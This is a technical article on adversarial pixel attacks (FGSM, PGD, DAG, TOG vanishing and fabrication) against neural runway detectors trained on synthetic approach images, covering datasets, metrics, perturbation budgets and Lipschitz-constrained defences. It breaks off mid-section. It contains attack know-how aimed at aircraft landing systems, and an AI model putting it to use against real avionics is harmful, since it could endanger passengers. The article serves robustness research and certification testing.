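# Digital adversarial attacks on neural runway detectors trained on synthetic approach images

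## Runway detectors and the synthetic images they learn from

A runway detector is a neural network that takes an image from an aircraft's forward-looking camera and returns one or more boxes around runways, each with a confidence score. It is the first component of a typical vision-based landing system, which uses camera images to work out where the aircraft is relative to the runway. Like other neural networks that process images, runway detectors can fail when someone makes a small change to the pixels that is computed to cause an error. Researchers call this change an adversarial perturbation. In a digital attack, the attacker changes the pixel values directly, after a camera or renderer has produced the image, and does not alter the runway or its surroundings. The detector may then miss the runway, misplace its box or report a runway that does not exist.

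To do this in flight, an attacker would need access to the image data on board, which would be hard to get. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, also treat attacks as stress tests, which show how a detector behaves when its input changes slightly in the worst possible direction. A detector that fails to detect the runway because of a change no pilot would notice is a problem for certification, even if no one ever attacks it.

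Airliners can already land themselves, but Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) note in *LARD* that the existing systems are expensive to install and maintain and reduce the number of landings an airport can handle per hour. A camera needs no equipment on the ground. Airbus Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes the goal as an aircraft that can land almost anywhere. Small private aircraft may have even more to gain. In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) cite a European figure that 41% of accidents with small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. They add that satellite navigation, the obvious alternative, can be jammed or spoofed.

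### From a camera image to a position

Daedalean, the Swiss company where Balduzzi and colleagues worked, built a camera-based landing system and flew eighteen approaches with it in Florida in March 2021. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) takes its three-stage design from Daedalean, and much of the research on runway detectors assumes a similar one. In stage one, a detector finds a box around the runway. The system crops the image around that box, and stage two locates the runway's four corners, and sometimes its edge lines, inside the crop. Stage three computes the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation) from where those points fall in the image, using ordinary geometry with no need for a neural network.

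Daedalean's own version differs in that it estimates six numbers instead of the runway's corners. Its camera takes six 3000×4096-pixel images per second. The system expands the detector's box to three times its size and rescales the result to a crop of only 128×128 pixels. From this crop, a second network outputs the two coordinates of the point where the runway's sides would meet at the horizon, three angles, and the distance in the image from that point to the runway's near end. Balduzzi and colleagues objected to corners because trees or weather can hide them and because they drop out of view once the aircraft crosses the threshold. They also objected that a small error in one corner changes the apparent angle between the runway's sides, which strongly affects the altitude estimate. The six numbers and the runway's true width, taken from a database, are enough to compute the pose. The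 width is necessary because a small runway nearby and a large one far away can look the same in a single camera's image.

Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge these drawbacks but use corners because anyone can mark four corners on any image without knowing anything about the camera.

Every stage after the first works on the crop, so an error in the box affects them all. If the detector misses the runway, there is nothing to crop and no position to compute. If the box cuts off part of the runway, stage two has to locate corners that are not in its input. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that pose estimation becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. A box that is much too large does less harm, but the runway then occupies fewer pixels of the rescaled crop, which makes the corner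 positions less precise. If the box surrounds a road or a field instead, Balduzzi and colleagues warn that stage two's output could be anything, because it was trained only on crops that contain a runway.

A complete system can tolerate some detector errors. If Daedalean's factor of three applies to each side of the box, the box can be off by its full width before the crop loses any of the runway. Daedalean also uses a tracker, conventional software that carries a runway's box forward when the detector loses it for a few frames and ignores boxes that appear only briefly. The system also checks for inputs unlike the training data. The open benchmarks include none of these safeguards and test the detector alone, one image at a time, so a runway missed in a benchmark would not necessarily cause a failed landing.

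### Why the training images are rendered

Real approach images are expensive to collect and label. Daedalean used more than 200,000 of them, from 14 airports. A trained operator needs about 20 seconds to label one image, so labelling them all would take over 1,100 hours. Three two-hour flights in Florida produced roughly 20,000 images. Few research groups can do this, and Daedalean has released neither its images nor its networks. Daedalean also added 30,000 synthetic images to its collection.

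Rendered images come with their labels almost for free. Someone records the latitude, longitude and altitude of a runway's four corners once. The renderer's camera position and orientation are known exactly, so the position of each corner in the image follows from two standard matrices:

*p* ∝ K(R*P* + *t*)

Here *P* is the corner's position in the world. R and *t* rotate and shift it into the camera's coordinate system, and K, which holds the focal length and the image centre, projects it onto the image. The smallest upright rectangle around the four projected corners is the true box. Annotating a runway once is therefore enough to label any number of rendered images, including views from positions a pilot would avoid.

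Synthetic images are less realistic than real photographs. Ducoffe and colleagues note that Google does not disclose how its tool processes satellite photographs, so the images may carry biases that nobody can check. Balduzzi and colleagues say that developers should never use synthetic data without a separate analysis, however realistic it looks to a person.

The datasets with published image counts compare as follows.

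| Dataset | Images | Size in pixels | Airports | Where the images come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD v1, training | 14,433 | 2448×2648 | 16 | Google Earth Studio |
| LARD v1, synthetic test | 2,221 | 2448×2648 | 40 | Google Earth Studio |
| LARD v1, real test | 103 | mostly 3840×2160 or 1920×1080 | 36 | videos of landings |
| LARD v2 | about 110,000 | 1024×1024 | 260 | three virtual globes and two flight simulators |
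| BARS | 10,256 | 1920×1080 | about 40 | X-Plane |

A group of French aerospace companies and research institutes, including Airbus, released the first version of LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) in 2023. Its synthetic images come from Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders flights over a three-dimensional globe covered in satellite photographs. The images show easy conditions, with clear daylight, a fully visible runway, and only one runway that the aircraft could be approaching. The camera is between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the aiming point. The training set has around 451 images of each runway and the synthetic test set about 28, but the test set covers many more airports, none of which appear in the training set.

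Most runways in LARD v1 have bounding boxes larger than 25×25 pixels, but developers usually shrink the images before training. Zouzou and colleagues used 640×640 images, in which a runway originally 25 pixels wide is about six pixels wide.

The 103 real images are used to test whether a detector trained on renderings also works on camera footage. There are few of them because the LARD team labelled them by hand, which was slow. They are enough to reveal a gross failure but too few to settle small differences between two detectors, since a single image can change the result by almost a full percentage point.

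LARD v2 is larger and harder than the first version. Bougacha and colleagues started from the 300 busiest airports in the world and kept the 260 with usable imagery, most of which have several runways. For every runway, they drew 30 random camera poses between 6,000 and 280 metres before the threshold. They rendered the same poses in the virtual globes Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS, and in the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The same coordinates correspond to slightly different places in each program, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes the label useless, so the team had to measure the corners separately for each program. They also discarded many images, such as those with smeared runway markings or a camera position inside a hill, which left about 110,000 of the roughly 150,000 that the plan would have produced.

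About half of the airports supply the training images and the other half the test images, so a detector cannot score well by memorising a particular place. Lébé and colleagues report about 57,000 images for training and 52,000 for testing. LARD v2 includes the same scenes in five renderings, so researchers can also compare image sources, and the choice of training source matters a good deal.

LARD v2 images can contain several runways. The dataset labels a runway as a proper target if the aircraft is inside that runway's approach cone, and as "extended" if the aircraft is slightly outside it. The test set has 53,610 proper targets and 8,178 extended runways. Detecting an extended runway can raise or lower a detector's score, depending on which labels the evaluator includes, so two scores on LARD v2 are comparable only if they use the same labels.

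The other two datasets are for segmentation, which means marking the exact pixels that belong to an object instead of drawing a box around it. In *BARS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) captured images in X-Plane from an altitude of 500 metres down to the runway, in varied weather and light, including darkness. They outlined a total of 30,201 runways, threshold markings and aiming-point markings. *VALNet* (2024) introduced the Runway Landing Dataset (RLD), which is also public and comes mainly from X-Plane. It covers whole landing sequences in different weather. Because both datasets come mostly or entirely from one simulator, a network trained on them may have learned X-Plane's visual style as much as the appearance of runways.

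### What the detectors output

Most of the detectors in runway research are one-stage detectors, which produce all their boxes in a single pass through the network.

The Single Shot MultiBox Detector, or SSD, turns the image into six grids of features, from fine to coarse. At every grid position it places several anchor boxes, which are rectangles of preset sizes and shapes. For each anchor, one part of the network scores "runway" against "background", and another outputs four numbers that shift and resize the anchor to fit the object. The fine grids detect small, distant runways, and the coarse grids detect large ones. Even the original version for 300×300-pixel images produces 8,732 candidate boxes per image, nearly all of them background.

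FCOS (Fully Convolutional One-Stage detector) does not use anchors. For each grid position, it predicts a class score and the distances from that position to the left, top, right and bottom sides of the box. It also predicts a score that lowers the confidence of boxes predicted from positions far from the object's center, since these boxes tend to be inaccurate.

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of detectors from several developers, and versions 5, 6, 8 and 11 appear in work on runways. For each anchor, YOLOv5 outputs a box, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a probability for each class. Its confidence score is objectness times class probability. YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 have neither anchors nor a separate objectness score, so a result for one version may not carry over to another.

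All of these detectors produce many overlapping boxes for the same runway, and a step called non-maximum suppression thins them out. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats with the most confident box that remains. The detector also drops boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. As pixels change, the confidence scores shift gradually, but the final list of boxes changes abruptly. A runway disappears from the output when its last candidate box falls below the threshold.

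Those jumps make guarantees about a detector hard to prove, and Lébé and colleagues list non-maximum suppression among the reasons for this difficulty. The network in *VerifIoU* (2024) avoids the problem because it is a plain convolutional network that regresses the coordinates of one box, with no anchors and no suppression step. The runway experiments used 40 LARD images of a single airport in Reykjavík, in clear weather, from 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away. The network is small enough to analyse, but it is far from a usable landing component because it always returns exactly one box, so it cannot indicate that there is no runway or that there are two.

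Segmentation networks are either mask-based or contour-based. Mask-based networks decide whether each pixel belongs to a runway, while contour-based networks predict the runway's outline, often by moving the points of a rough outline to the runway's edge. Chen and colleagues tested eleven networks of both types on BARS. VALNet's network is a modified YOLOv8, according to *Related Works*, a Carnegie Mellon University project page on runway segmentation.

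In stage two, corner networks take the crop and output the pixel coordinates of the runway's corners. These coordinates go directly into the pose calculation.

### Scoring a box

The standard measure of a predicted box is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 50 high, an area of 2,000 pixels. One detector predicts a box of the correct size but 8 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 32 × 50 = 1,600 pixels and together cover 2,400, so the IoU is 0.67. Another detector predicts a box 50 pixels wide and 60 high that contains the whole true box. These boxes share 2,000 pixels and together cover 3,000, so the IoU is also 0.67.

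For a landing system, the second prediction is better because its box contains the whole runway, while the first box misses a strip of it. Intersection over area, or IoA, is the shared area divided by the area of the true box alone. It is 0.8 for the shifted box and 1 for the large one. Even a narrow missing strip matters, because a tight box around a four-cornered runway has at least one corner on each of its sides. A predicted edge that falls inside the true box therefore always cuts off a corner, and stage two needs the corners. IoA cannot be used alone because a box around the entire image also scores 1, so Zouzou and colleagues require both an IoA of 1 and a minimum IoU.

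Mean average precision (mAP) measures a detector's performance over a whole test set. The evaluator ranks the predicted boxes from all images by confidence. In mAP@50, a box is correct if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box that no higher-ranked prediction has already matched. After each box, going down the list, the evaluator computes precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of all true runways found so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes. When "runway" is the only class, mAP equals average precision.

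A detector tested on three runways might return a correct box with confidence 0.9, a false one with 0.8 and a correct one with 0.6, and miss the third runway. Its average precision would be 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.56. If the false box had a confidence of 0.5 instead, below both correct ones, the score would be 0.67, the same as with no false box. So false boxes don't lower mAP@50 if they rank below all the correct ones, and the metric can understate the effect of an attack meant to create them.

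Runway detectors score high on clean images. A YOLOv8 that Bougacha and colleagues trained on LARD v2 reached an mAP@50 of 96.7% on airports outside its training set. But a detector can reach a high mAP even when its boxes cut off part of the runway. Zouzou and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on LARD v1 and measured an mAP of 96.88% on the test images. When they also required each box to contain the whole runway, the score fell to 0.77%. With the same requirement, YOLOv6's score fell from 98.13% to 1.31%.

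The low strict score is less alarming than it looks, because a box fails if it misses even a pixel of the runway, and a detector that learns to fit boxes tightly will nearly always have some edge slightly inside it. Zouzou and colleagues enlarged YOLOv5's boxes by margins estimated on separate images, about nine pixels per side on average. The strict score rose to 56.86%, and ordinary mAP fell only to 92.67%. A fixed margin is a simple repair on clean images, but its statistical guarantee holds only if the images in use resemble the ones used to set the margin. An attacker who adds an adversarial perturbation deliberately breaks that condition. The damage might not show up in mAP@50, because an attack could push an edge of the box far enough inward to cut off a corner of the runway and still leave the IoU above 0.5.

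## How a pixel attack on a detector is built and how its size is measured

Someone who wants a runway detector to fail on a barely altered image has an optimisation problem to solve. Let *x* be the image, as an array of pixel values between 0 and 1, D the detector and *y* the correct answer, which here is the true runway box. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(D(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ *x* + δ ≤ 1

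L is a loss, a number that grows as the detector's output gets worse in some chosen respect. ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation under some norm, and ε is the perturbation budget. The last condition keeps every pixel value within the allowed range. Lébé and colleagues state their attacks on runway detectors in this form, and most other attacks are variants that differ in the loss, the measure of size, or the method of searching for δ.

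### Following the gradient

When a network is trained, the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights shows how to adjust them. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the same kind of gradient with respect to the pixels. For each pixel value, this gradient shows whether a small increase or decrease would raise the loss, and how steeply.

The simplest attack uses the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

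*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇L(*x*))

Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation with the same largest change could raise it more. Goodfellow and colleagues also use the linear case to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of *n* inputs whose weights have average magnitude *m*. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*. This increase is proportional to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε, and a 1024×1024 colour image has over three million inputs.

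Real networks are not linear, so the gradient at *x* is only a good guide close to *x*. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇L(*x*ₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves the result to the nearest image within the budget. When the budget limits the largest change to any pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), projecting means clipping each value to within ε of its original. The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because climbing L is the same as descending −L.

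With an ℓ2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes, the step changes too. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, give a version that amounts to

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · *g*/‖*g*‖₂), with *g* = ∇L(*x*ₜ)

If the accumulated perturbation is larger than ε, Π scales all of it down by the same factor to size ε. The difference between the sign step and the ℓ2 step matters for small objects. The sign step changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels in a corner of the sky that barely affect the output. The ℓ2 step changes each value in proportion to its gradient, so the largest changes are where the detector is most sensitive.

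PGD has a reputation as a strong attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image and reached many different perturbations with nearly equal losses. They conjecture that no attack based on gradients alone will do much better. But their evidence comes from classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and it may not carry over to detectors with thousands of candidate boxes. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof. If PGD fails to hide a runway, a better attack may still succeed.

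### Choosing which loss to raise

An image classifier can fail in only one way, by giving the wrong label. A detector can fail in several, and its training loss is a sum of terms for its different outputs. An attacker can raise any of them. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) writes the loss of a detector with an explicit background class in two parts. With runway as the only other class, they become

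L_cls = − Σ log *p*ᵢ(runway) − Σ log *p*ⱼ

L_loc = Σ *h*(*b̂*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

The index *i* runs over the candidate boxes that training matches to a true runway, and *j* runs over the candidates that should be classified as background. *p* is the predicted probability, *b̂* and *b* are the predicted and true box coordinates, and *h* is a penalty that grows with the error. SSD uses this form. YOLOv5 also has an objectness score, which adds a third term.

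Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, separated PGD on the classification loss, L_cls, from PGD on the box-position loss. On an approach image, L_cls grows when candidates on the runway lose confidence and when candidates on grass or taxiways gain it. An attack that raises L_cls may therefore make the detector lose the runway, report false runways, or both, and the attacker does not control which.

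Raising L_loc pushes the box coordinates away from the truth without using the confidence scores. If it works as intended, the detector returns a confident box in the wrong place. For a landing system this could be worse than a miss, since nothing in the output suggests a problem. For a distant runway 60 pixels wide and 20 high, even a vertical shift of 7 pixels, less than 1% of the height of a 1024-pixel image, lowers the IoU to 0.48, so the box no longer counts as correct in mAP@50.

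The two attacks are less distinct in practice than in the formulas. Zhang and Wang tested both on an SSD trained on Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. They used a single gradient step and a budget of 8 grey levels, and examined the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression. Each attack damaged both the classification and the box positions. Zhang and Wang attribute this to the base network that both outputs share, where a weakness affects both. Non-maximum suppression also links the two outputs, because it uses scores and positions together. A low mAP@50 under the box-position attack may therefore mean that the detector lost confidence in the boxes rather than that the boxes moved.

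**DAG.** Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced Dense Adversary Generation, or DAG, for detectors that first propose regions and then classify them. DAG assigns a wrong label to every proposed region that covers an object and raises the sum

Σ [*f*_wrong(region) − *f*_true(region)]

where *f* is the network's raw score for a class. After each step it drops the regions that the network already misclassifies and continues with the rest. The original DAG has no fixed budget. Each step changes no pixel value by more than half a grey level, and the attack stops when every region has the wrong label or after 150 steps. Lébé and colleagues later ran it with a fixed ℓ2 budget on other datasets.

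On a runway image, the only wrong label available is "background", so DAG would hide the runway by lowering the runway score and raising the background score of every candidate around it. Lébé and colleagues mark DAG as not applicable to runways without giving a reason, but this is a likely one.

**TOG.** Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, let the attacker choose the kind of failure. TOG stands for targeted adversarial objectness gradient. The attacker writes down a set of target detections, O*, and takes steps that lower the ordinary training loss as if O* were the truth:

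*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ − α · sign(∇L(*x*ₜ; O*)))

For the vanishing attack, O* is empty, so the steps move the image towards one in which the detector finds no objects. This lowers the confidence of every candidate. If the attack succeeds on an approach image, the detector returns no box and the landing system has nothing to crop.

For the fabrication attack, O* is the list of objects the detector found in the clean image, and the attacker reverses the sign so that the loss rises. Chow and colleagues found that this fills the image with confident false objects, even though the attack targets the whole loss. A plausible reason is that nearly all candidates are background, and each adds to the loss as its confidence grows. On an approach image, the detector would report runways on fields, roads or water, and the second stage of the landing system would then look for runway corners in a crop that has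 none.

The third TOG attack, mislabelling, keeps the objects but changes their classes. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples, a stop sign becomes an umbrella. The target can be the least likely class or the second most likely one, and neither exists when runway is the only class. A candidate box is then either a runway or nothing, so the nearest equivalent of mislabelling is vanishing. Lébé and colleagues also omit this attack for runways. It would be meaningful, and dangerous, against a detector with separate classes for runways and taxiways, or for the left and right runways of a parallel pair.

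Chow and colleagues ran their attacks for ten steps of about 2 grey levels each, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8. On Pascal VOC, the mAP of a YOLOv3 detector fell from 83.43% to 0.31% under vanishing and to 1.41% under fabrication. The mAP of an SSD with 300×300-pixel inputs fell from 78.09% to 5.58% under vanishing and to 7.34% under fabrication. The two attacks produce similar scores even though vanishing lowers recall, because the detector finds nothing, and fabrication lowers precision, because most of what the detector finds is false.

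TOG also refers to more than one formula. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses only the objectness loss for vanishing and fabrication attacks, whereas the original TOG uses the full loss. SSD has no objectness score, and Lébé and colleagues say their vanishing attack targets the global SSD loss.

### Converting between budgets

Nearly all of this work measures perturbations with one of two norms. If δ has *n* values,

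‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²)

The L∞ and L2 norms of a perturbation δ are related by ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √*n* · ‖δ‖∞, where *n* is the number of values in the image. A 1024×1024 colour image has three values per pixel, so *n* is 3,145,728 and √*n* is about 1,774. On the 0 to 1 scale, one grey level of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039.

Lébé and colleagues attack runway images of this size with an ℓ2 budget of ε = 1.0, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in one area. If the attacker spreads it evenly, each value changes by 1/1,774, or about 0.14 grey levels. If the attacker changes only a runway of 60×20 pixels, each of its 3,600 values can change by 1/60, or about 4 grey levels. Changing a single colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 also uses the entire budget.

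The most common ℓ∞ budget in the literature on detectors is 8/255, or 8 grey levels. On a 1024×1024 colour image, it allows an ℓ2 size of up to 8/255 × 1,774, or about 56, which is 56 times Lébé and colleagues' budget. On the runway, the difference is only about a factor of two, 8 grey levels against 4. The runway comparison is more relevant if the attack works through the runway's own pixels, and the whole-image comparison is more relevant if it works through the rest of the image.

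The same budget also allows a larger average change per value in a smaller image. Lébé and colleagues attack Pascal VOC images at ε = 3.0, three times the runway budget, but because those images are only 300×300 pixels, the average change per value can be ten times as large as in the runway images.

| Budget | Image | Grey levels per value, if all change equally | Largest change to one value, in grey levels | Largest possible ℓ2 size |
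|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 1024×1024 | 0.14 | 255 | 1.0 |
| ℓ2, 3.0 | 300×300 | 1.5 | 255 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1024×1024 | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 1024×1024 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

All these conversions assume pixel values from 0 to 1, but not every paper uses that scale. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, an ε of 0.007 equals one step of an 8-bit image because their network rescales pixel values to a wider range. On the 0 to 1 scale, 0.007 would be nearly two steps. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found a worse inconsistency in what ε limits. Some attacks apply it to the finished perturbation, but another applies it only to each step, and one attack with ε set to 5 produced a largest change of 7. A budget is only informative if the paper also gives the norm, the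 scale and the image size, and says whether ε limits the final result.

Neither norm measures how visible a change is. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure perfectly captures human perception, and Winter and colleagues recommend adding a perceptual measure to the norms.

### What rounding and resizing do to a perturbation

Cameras and image files usually store whole grey levels, while the search methods above produce fractional ones. If a stored value is 100 and the attack changes it to 100.3, rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 100. Rounding erases every change smaller than half a grey level. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004 is about a tenth of a grey level, so a perturbation of that size disappears when the image is saved in 8 bits.

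If an ℓ∞ budget is smaller than one grey level, the only 8-bit image within it is the original. A proof that a network withstands every perturbation up to 0.0004 therefore covers only one image that an 8-bit camera could produce at that resolution.

An ℓ2 budget has no such cut-off, because whether a perturbation survives rounding depends on how it is distributed. At a budget of 1.0, rounding erases an evenly spread perturbation of 0.14 grey levels but leaves one that changes the runway by 4 grey levels almost intact. The same budget can change 65,025 values, about 2% of the image, by one grey level each. Lébé and colleagues define an attacked image as any array of real numbers between 0 and 1, so their scores do not measure how much damage would remain after rounding. Xie and colleagues' measurements suggest that real perturbations are uneven. Their DAG perturbations for detectors average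 between 0.2 and 0.4 grey levels per value, but in their printed example single values change by up to almost 10.

The rounding method also matters. *DMS* (2024) lists three common methods: rounding up, rounding to the nearest integer and cutting off the decimals. If a pixel's original value is 100, cutting off the decimals turns 100.3 into 100 but 99.7 into 99, so it erases small increases and enlarges small decreases to a full grey level.

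An attacker can plan for rounding. Carlini and Wagner round their perturbation and, if the attack stops working, repair it by changing one pixel value at a time. In their tests on classifiers, this repair never failed. They also fooled a large image classifier by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats the choice between rounding up and down as a separate optimisation problem, and *DMS* uses the gradient to decide. Rounding can break a saved attack that was computed without allowing for it, but it is a poor defence. It hardly matters with large perturbation budgets, and Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely affects FGSM at an ε of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels.

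Resizing complicates this further, because attackers usually compute δ for the image that enters the network, and the camera's image may be much larger. Shrinking a 2448×2648-pixel LARD v1 image to 640×640 gives each new pixel the area of about 16 old ones. If the software averages those 16 and keeps the decimals, raising one of them by one grey level raises the new pixel by 1/16 of a level, so a perturbation far below one grey level can reach the network from an ordinary 8-bit image. If the software rounds again after shrinking, it removes most of such a perturbation. Some resizing methods use only a few of the 16 pixels, so the attacker can ignore the rest.

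The size of the perturbation also depends on the stage at which it is measured. Stretching a pattern over 16 times as many pixels, without changing its strength at each pixel, makes its ℓ2 size four times as large, so the same attack has a different ε at the camera than at the network. This difference doesn't arise in Lébé and colleagues' tests on LARD v2, because the images are already 1024×1024 pixels, the size their network takes.

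### What the attacker needs

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, assume that a digital attacker has no access to the physical scene or to image capture. In an aircraft, such an attacker could alter the image only in the feed or in the software between the camera and the network. A change on the camera's data link has to consist of whole grey levels and survive resizing. If the attacker instead changes the image in memory just before the network, the change is not rounded or resized, so it can use fractions of a grey level.

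Besides access to the images, attacks require different amounts of knowledge about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which FGSM, PGD, DAG and TOG all need. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send images to the network and observe the boxes and scores, or attack a substitute network and hope that the attack also works on the original. Papers use "grey-box" for cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Carlini and Wagner defend white-box access as a conservative assumption, because attackers can often train a substitute. Their argument is relevant to a proprietary system like Daedalean's, where white-box access seems unrealistic.

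Time also limits the attacker. Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds on a desktop graphics card to compute a vanishing attack on one image for a small YOLOv3, but Daedalean's camera leaves only 0.17 seconds between images. Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any image. It took eight hours to prepare and then about a thousandth of a second to apply. It was weaker than the attack tailored to each image, which lowered the detector's mAP from 72.51% to 0.58%, but it still lowered mAP to 20.44%.

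### Intruder or stress test

The same experiment may be convincing as a stress test and weak as a model of an intruder, or the reverse.

Winter and colleagues, who have intruders in mind, call the sensitivity of detectors a serious security risk. A small perturbation helps an intruder because the image still looks normal to a pilot who sees it on a display, it may pass a check for unusual inputs, and the failure could later look like an ordinary detector error.

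An intruder who can write to the image feed has easier options than a pixel attack. They could freeze the picture, replay a recording of another approach, or change the box coordinates after the network has produced them, all without computing a gradient. A small perturbation budget makes most sense when the attacker has to get an image past human eyes, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of someone publishing images on the web to fool a classifier. An intruder on board has no particular reason to limit the perturbation to an ℓ2 size of 1.0.

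The experiment can be read as a sensitivity test, which does not require an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should respond the same way to two images if every difference between them is smaller than the precision of the data. By the same argument, if a runway disappears from a detector's output after an average change of 0.14 grey levels, probably less than the camera's own noise, the detector is relying on something other than what a person would recognise as a runway. A detector that withstands the worst perturbation within a budget also withstands every other perturbation within it, whether the cause is an attacker, a compression artefact or a faulty sensor.

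A detector's collapse under attack is very weak evidence of how often it will fail in service, because accidental noise almost never matches the most damaging pattern. This is the main weakness of reading attack results as a measure of sensitivity. Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of their perturbations, which keeps the size the same but destroys the pattern. One detector's mAP was 72.07% on clean images, 3.36% under attack and 71.97% with the shuffled perturbations.

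The budgets also exclude most of the changes that real images undergo. Brightening a 1024×1024 colour image by a single grey level changes it by an ℓ2 distance of about 7, while the budget in the runway tests is ε = 1.0. Robustness within that budget therefore does not guarantee robustness to a slightly longer exposure. Fog, glare and motion blur cause much larger changes still.

On balance, white-box runway tests like Lébé and colleagues' are better read as measurements of sensitivity. The attacker has the weights, real-valued pixels and as much time as the search takes, and the tests use single images without a tracker. These conditions are far too favourable to the attacker for a realistic model of an intruder, but they suit a worst-case measurement. Such a test is most useful for comparing two detectors under the same budget, provided that the attack is equally effective against both,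 which can be hard to ensure. For example, defensive distillation cut the success rate of known attacks on classifiers from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built better attacks that succeeded on every image.

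## White-box attacks on SSD and FCOS, with and without Lipschitz constraints

In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues published the most direct white-box test of runway detectors. They trained SSD and FCOS on LARD v2 and attacked both with full access to the weights. They then ran the same attacks on versions of the two detectors rebuilt so that a small change in the image can change most of the network's outputs by only a limited amount.

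All the detectors have a VGG backbone, a plain stack of convolutional layers that extracts the features from which later layers predict boxes. SSD usually takes 300×300-pixel images. Shrinking the 1024×1024 images to that size would reduce a 60-pixel-wide runway to about 18 pixels, so Lébé and colleagues kept the full resolution. They also removed the two coarsest grids from FCOS, because LARD contains only small objects and training was more stable without those grids.

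The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1.0. Two of the four attacks use PGD with 40 steps, one to raise the classification loss and the other to raise the box-position loss. The other two are TOG's fabrication and vanishing attacks, with 50 steps each. Together the attacks need 180 gradient computations per image, or over nine million for the roughly 52,000 test images, so Lébé and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images. They measured clean performance on the full test set.

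### How the standard detectors failed

On clean images, SSD reached an mAP@50 of 95.1% and FCOS reached 96.5%. Both are close to the 96.7% of the YOLOv8 that Bougacha and colleagues trained, although small differences mean little here. The same YOLOv8 scores only 90.8% when the evaluation also includes extended runways, which it was not trained to detect. SSD and FCOS are at least competent detectors, so poor training doesn't explain their results under attack.

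Under the attack on the classification loss, mAP@50 fell to 2.6% for SSD and 16.0% for FCOS. It fell to 1.6% and 2.2% under the attack on box positions, 4.3% and 7.5% under fabrication, and 16.0% and 5.2% under vanishing.

Neither architecture was clearly more robust in these tests. SSD did better against the vanishing attack and FCOS did better against the classification attack, but an attacker can choose which attack to use, and the position attack reduced both detectors to about 2%. SSD's 16.0% under the vanishing attack is due more to the limits of that attack than to any strength of SSD, since perturbations of the same size can reduce its score to 1.6%.

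Lébé and colleagues also ran the position attack on SSD at budgets from 0 to 1.0. The standard version lost most of its performance even at small budgets. The rebuilt versions declined more gradually and performed better than the standard one over the whole range. FCOS showed the same pattern under the classification attack.

### Limiting how far the output can move

A function *f* is L-Lipschitz if, for any two inputs,

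‖*f*(*x*₁) − *f*(*x*₂)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖₂

The smallest L for which this holds is the function's Lipschitz constant. If a network's constant is 1, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 can change its output by at most 1.0.

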